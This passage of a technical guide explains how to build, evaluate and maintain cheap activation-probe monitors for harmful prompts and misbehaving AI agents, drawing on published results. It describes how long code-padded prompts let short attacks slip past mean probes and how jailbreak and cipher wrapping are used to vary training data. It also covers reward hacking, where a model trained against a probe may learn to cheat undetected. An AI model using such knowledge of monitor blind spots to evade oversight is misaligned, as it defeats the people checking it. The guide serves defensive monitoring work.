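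Cunningham and colleagues relied on generated text even more heavily, with about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They varied the prompts by translating them, encoding them in ciphers and wrapping them in jailbreak templates. A team can use the same procedure with fewer prompts.

### Splitting by source

The team should divide its real examples into training and test sets before generating anything. If the training set contains a generated paraphrase of a real threat in the test set, the probe has effectively trained on that test example. Each paraphrase has to go in the same set as its original.

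Ordinary messages also need to be split between training, validation and testing. Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product, then used non-programming messages from another for validation and programming messages from that second product for testing. This split is demanding, but it imitates what happens when a company launches a detector on a product it wasn't trained on.

With 40 positives from four sources, the team might train on 25 from two sources and test on the 15 from the other two. If the probe catches 12 of those 15, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 52% to 96%. The team could use this result to reject a very bad probe, but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

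### Training a cheap monitor

Cunningham and colleagues report that using a separate language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. They looked for cheaper options that reuse the guarded model's computation.

One option was a linear probe, which they tried in three forms. The mean probe is the simple average described earlier. The suffix probe is a prompted probe that reads the last token of an added question about harmful biology. The moving-average probe gives every token a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, then computes

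$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

and uses the highest $m_t$ as the score for the prompt. Three suspicious tokens in a row, each with a score of 1, raise $m_t$ from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the other 997 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt scored 0, a plain average of the scores would be only 0.003.

The other option was to copy the last layer of the model, or the last few, and retrain the copy to classify content as harmful or not. This classifier branches off from the main model, so retraining it can't change the answers users receive.

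| Monitor | Added computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier that adds 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier that adds 25% |

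The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

Cunningham and colleagues measured performance only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because an ordinary AUC mostly reflects performance at rates too high for practical use. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that human testers had used successfully against another Claude model. Those testers did not know about the probes, whereas adversaries who do may try to evade them.

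A plain probe is the natural place to start for a team with 40 positive examples, because the evidence for retraining a layer comes from 70,000 examples and a layer has millions of weights or more.

### What broke the Gemini probes

A probe can do well on short messages and fail completely on long ones. Kramár and colleagues tested this with prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit. They placed a short harmful request before, after or among large amounts of program code. They did the same with harmless requests to measure false positives.

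| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives, long ordinary prompts | False positives, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Moving-average probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

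The mean probe missed almost every long attack because a request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt. Attention pooling has a similar problem. The important token that received 58% of the weight in the earlier example of a 40-token message would receive about 0.006% among 900,000 tokens.

The moving-average probe has the opposite weakness. It uses the highest value in the prompt, so a long harmless prompt has many chances to score high. It also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations, probably because a few suspicious words were enough to trigger it.

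The windowed attention probe combines the two ideas. For every window of ten consecutive tokens, it computes a weighted average of the evidence $v_j$, using attention weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

The highest of these averages becomes the prompt's score. Text outside that window doesn't lower the score, and a single odd token affects it less than it would in a plain maximum over tokens. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on both short and long prompts was about as accurate, but training it took 22 times the resources.

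They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the overall error by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas the choice of design made a difference of almost four points. A team with little time should therefore try several ways of pooling tokens before it tries many random starts.

Some of these comparisons rest on few examples. The published rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that the test contained 61 such conversations. The windowed probe's rate of 11.5% would then be seven conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 22%. The difference between that probe and the mean probe is two conversations.

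### Setting the threshold

Teams have to decide how many missed attacks they will accept in exchange for fewer false positives. Kramár and colleagues made this choice explicit by picking the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on one dataset and $w_i$ is its weight. They used a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary messages, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on near-misses. Because attacks are rare, flagging one more ordinary message in every hundred counts as much as missing ten more attacks in every hundred.

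The incitement team probably has too few validation positives to balance errors so finely. It can set the threshold from ordinary traffic instead, but that traffic contains some hidden positives. Suppose the team wants a false positive rate of 0.1%, runs the probe on 100,000 messages and sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score. If 0.1% of the messages are harmful, most of those top 100 could be real positives, and the threshold would be much stricter than intended. The team should instead label the few hundred highest-scoring messages, remove the real positives and set the threshold at the score of the 100th remaining message.

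### Why most flags can still be wrong

The windowed probe caught 91% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks, about 12% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

A monitor from Goodfire has a harder version of this problem. It looks for reward hacking, which happens when an AI agent scores well on a task by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a clear internal signal accompanying this behaviour. In October 2026, the company offered such a monitor on Baseten, a service that runs AI models for other companies. Press accounts of its accuracy differ. One pair of figures is 94% of bad sessions caught with 8.7% false flags, and another is 93% with 5.5%. If the false flags are a share of good sessions, the results for a million sessions, 1,000 of them bad, would be:

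| Reported figures | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 8.7% | 940 | 86,913 | 1.1% |
| 93% and 5.5% | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |

The two accounts thus agree that one flag is not enough to justify punishing a user or stopping an agent. The monitor would be much more useful where cheating is common. If one session in ten were bad, its precision would be between 55% and 65%. Cheating can be that common in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a Goodfire experiment in which models learned to open a forbidden file of answers almost every time.

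### Adding a second, costlier check

When most flags are wrong, teams can use the probe to decide which messages deserve a more expensive check. Following Cunningham and colleagues, the cost per harmless message is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the probe, $C_2$ is the cost of the second classifier and $f$ is the share of harmless messages that the probe passes on. Harmful messages are too rare to affect the total much. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as a full-sized classifier and an $f$ of 5%, the total is 5.1% of the cost of checking everything. Replacing the probe with a retrained layer at 4.25% raises this to 9.25%, so the layer has to be noticeably more accurate to be worth using.

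Checking flagged sessions with a language model can greatly improve precision. Suppose the monitor with 93% recall and 5.5% false flags passes everything it flags to a language model, which confirms 95% of the bad sessions and wrongly confirms 1% of the good ones. Of a million sessions, the model would read about 56,000 and confirm 884 bad ones and 549 good ones, a precision of 62%. The 1% error rate is optimistic, because the good sessions that the probe wrongly flagged are likely to be harder to classify than average. If the model wrongly confirmed 10% of them, precision would be 14%.

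In Anthropic's tests, lightweight first stages cut computation by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first removed some messages that the second would have wrongly flagged.

Google's system applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Very low and very high scores are accepted as final, and only the cases in between go to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that one such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Another, which sent 8% of prompts to the model, did better still. However, the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best combinations using the test data, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence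 for better accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, reached a similar conclusion about combining probes and classifiers, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026).

When a class is rare, it matters a great deal which messages are passed to a second model. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two models' scores. This works on their test sets because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls where the probe's classifications are least certain. In traffic with 0.1% harmful messages, nearly everything around the median is plainly harmless. The messages most worth checking score near the top, so a team that copied the median rule would never send them to the second model. The second model should instead receive messages that score just above or below the decision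 threshold.

Estimates of how much compute probes save vary widely. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a language model uses more than 10,000 times as much compute as their probes, while McKenzie and colleagues give a factor of about a million. The two groups used different probes and compared them with different models. In a two-stage system, the precise factor hardly matters because the second stage uses nearly all the compute.

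### Running in shadow and reviewing the flags

Before letting a detector block anything, the team should run it in shadow, scoring live traffic without acting on the results, and have people read what it flags. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, gives unusually detailed results from such a review, although its detector uses language models instead of a probe. Snowflake looked for misuse of AI agents in its internal records before letting the detector intervene.

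| Reviewers' verdict | Flagged sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| Needs more context | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Reviewers confirmed only 3.4% of the 610 flags as real detections. If all 28 undecided cases were also real, the figure would be 8%. Most of the false flags came from legitimate work that involves the same actions as an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Reviewers could not judge these cases from the flagged action alone, so they had to read the original request and find out whether the person had authorisation.

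A team that reviews only flagged messages will not find the harmful ones its detector missed. OpenAI partly solves this problem in its system for monitoring AI agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a first layer of probes, tuned to catch as much as possible, which sends suspicious activity to an AI reviewer. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag.

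If a million sessions include 1,000 bad ones and a probe catches 900, 100 remain among the unflagged sessions. A random 5% sample of the unflagged sessions would contain about five of these. Each one found represents 20, so the estimate of missed sessions would be right on average, but finding five is consistent with anything from about 30 to 230 missed sessions. The probe's recall could then be anywhere from 80% to 97%. The check also takes a lot of review work. If the probe flagged 1% of good sessions, the random sample would be more than four times as large as the set of flagged sessions.

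When a probe flags an agent, the activations behind the flag may reflect a suspicious prompt or situation instead of what the agent is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of using a model's activations to warn of a harmful action before it happens. They report negative results for all three, on models from three families. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the situation was risky and whether the agent did something wrong. Otherwise, a team may retrain its probe on labels that mix the two.

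### Adding corrected cases and retraining

Each review produces new labelled examples. Confirmed flags become positives, false flags become near-miss negatives, and the random sample occasionally contains a kind of positive that the probe missed. Even a few examples from where the detector will run can help.

McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on generated text and trained it further on conversations from the datasets used for testing. Adding just 32 conversations, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe, and with enough of them it outperformed the best language model in the comparison. The generated text still helped when they had 256 real conversations, so it is worth keeping once better examples arrive. For a rare class, finding the 16 positives would take much more work than it did in these balanced datasets.

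The team should put some of the corrected cases in the test set instead of the training set, and keep an older part of the test set fixed. If the team adds all 561 false flags to the training data and then tests the new probe on them, the probe will look much better even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. Even held-out false flags would favour the new probe, for the same reason that near-misses collected with one unit favour the others.

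Retraining changes the scale of the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. After setting a new one, the team can run both probes on the same traffic and read only the messages that just one probe flags. If the old probe flags 3,200 messages, the new one flags 3,000, and 2,700 appear on both lists, the team has to read 800 messages instead of 3,500 to find out which probe is better.

### Dictionary features in production

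Most published detectors in use are plain probes. An exception is Goodfire's detector of personal information for Rakuten. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* presents it as one of the first uses of sparse autoencoders with a production model. The probes performed about as well as language models that judged the same text, and cost much less.

The approach comes from the Anthropic comparison with maximum pooling described earlier, which Bricken and colleagues published in 2024. Tillman and Mossing later confirmed the comparison's result in their own tests.

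A detector can add little computation because it needs only the features that its probe uses. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, computing one feature takes about 4,000 multiplications per token. A probe on 128 features needs about half a million, compared with 262 million for a full dictionary of 65,536 features. Keeping the autoencoder matched to the model is the larger burden for the team.

### Looking after the labelled set

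A small labelled set will probably outlast several probes, so the team should be able to reconstruct how it made each probe. Snowflake freezes the data, prompts, model choice and policy settings for every run. For a probe, the team also needs to record the layer, pooling method and threshold. With each message, it should store the source, the policy version used to label it and, for generated text, the original example. If a labeller later changes the label on a real threat, the team can then find every paraphrase that inherited the wrong label.

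The labelled set contains harmful material and sometimes private conversations, so only people who need it should have access. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the traffic they used. Snowflake redacts sensitive data before a model reads a session, and rejects the whole session if a final scan still finds any. Companies can also restrict access to a model's internal units. Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content from its public service but let safety researchers apply to study them (*Our approach to safety*).

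Better detectors can make reviewing more distressing. At 1.7% precision, about one in every 60 sessions a reviewer reads is harmful, but after a second check with 62% precision, most of them are. Teams that deal with violent or abusive material should limit the time anyone spends on it and let people decline categories they find especially upsetting. Teams can also hide parts of an image or conversation that the reviewer doesn't need to see.

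Labelled examples can leak into the training data of the model that the detector monitors. If a future model has trained on the test messages, its activations on them may be unusually distinctive, and the probe will seem better than it is. The team should exclude the labelled set from the training data and search that data for copies of it.

Using a probe in training can also make its later scores hard to interpret. In the Goodfire research that Booth describes, researchers used a probe to penalise models for cheating, which sharply reduced the behaviour in models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. If developers later used the same probe as a monitor, a low score could mean that the model had stopped cheating or that it now cheated in a way the probe didn't detect. A separate probe would help, but the developers would also need evidence that doesn't come from activations, such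 as a record of which files the model opened.

A model update can break a probe even when users notice no difference, because the probe's weights were fitted to the activations of one version. A major update may change what a given neuron responds to. The probe may still rank messages well after a minor update, but all its scores may shift slightly, which can double the number of false flags. The texts and their labels remain valid, so the team can run them through the new model, retrain the probe and reset the threshold on recent traffic. It should do this before the new model goes live, and then repeat the shadow run.
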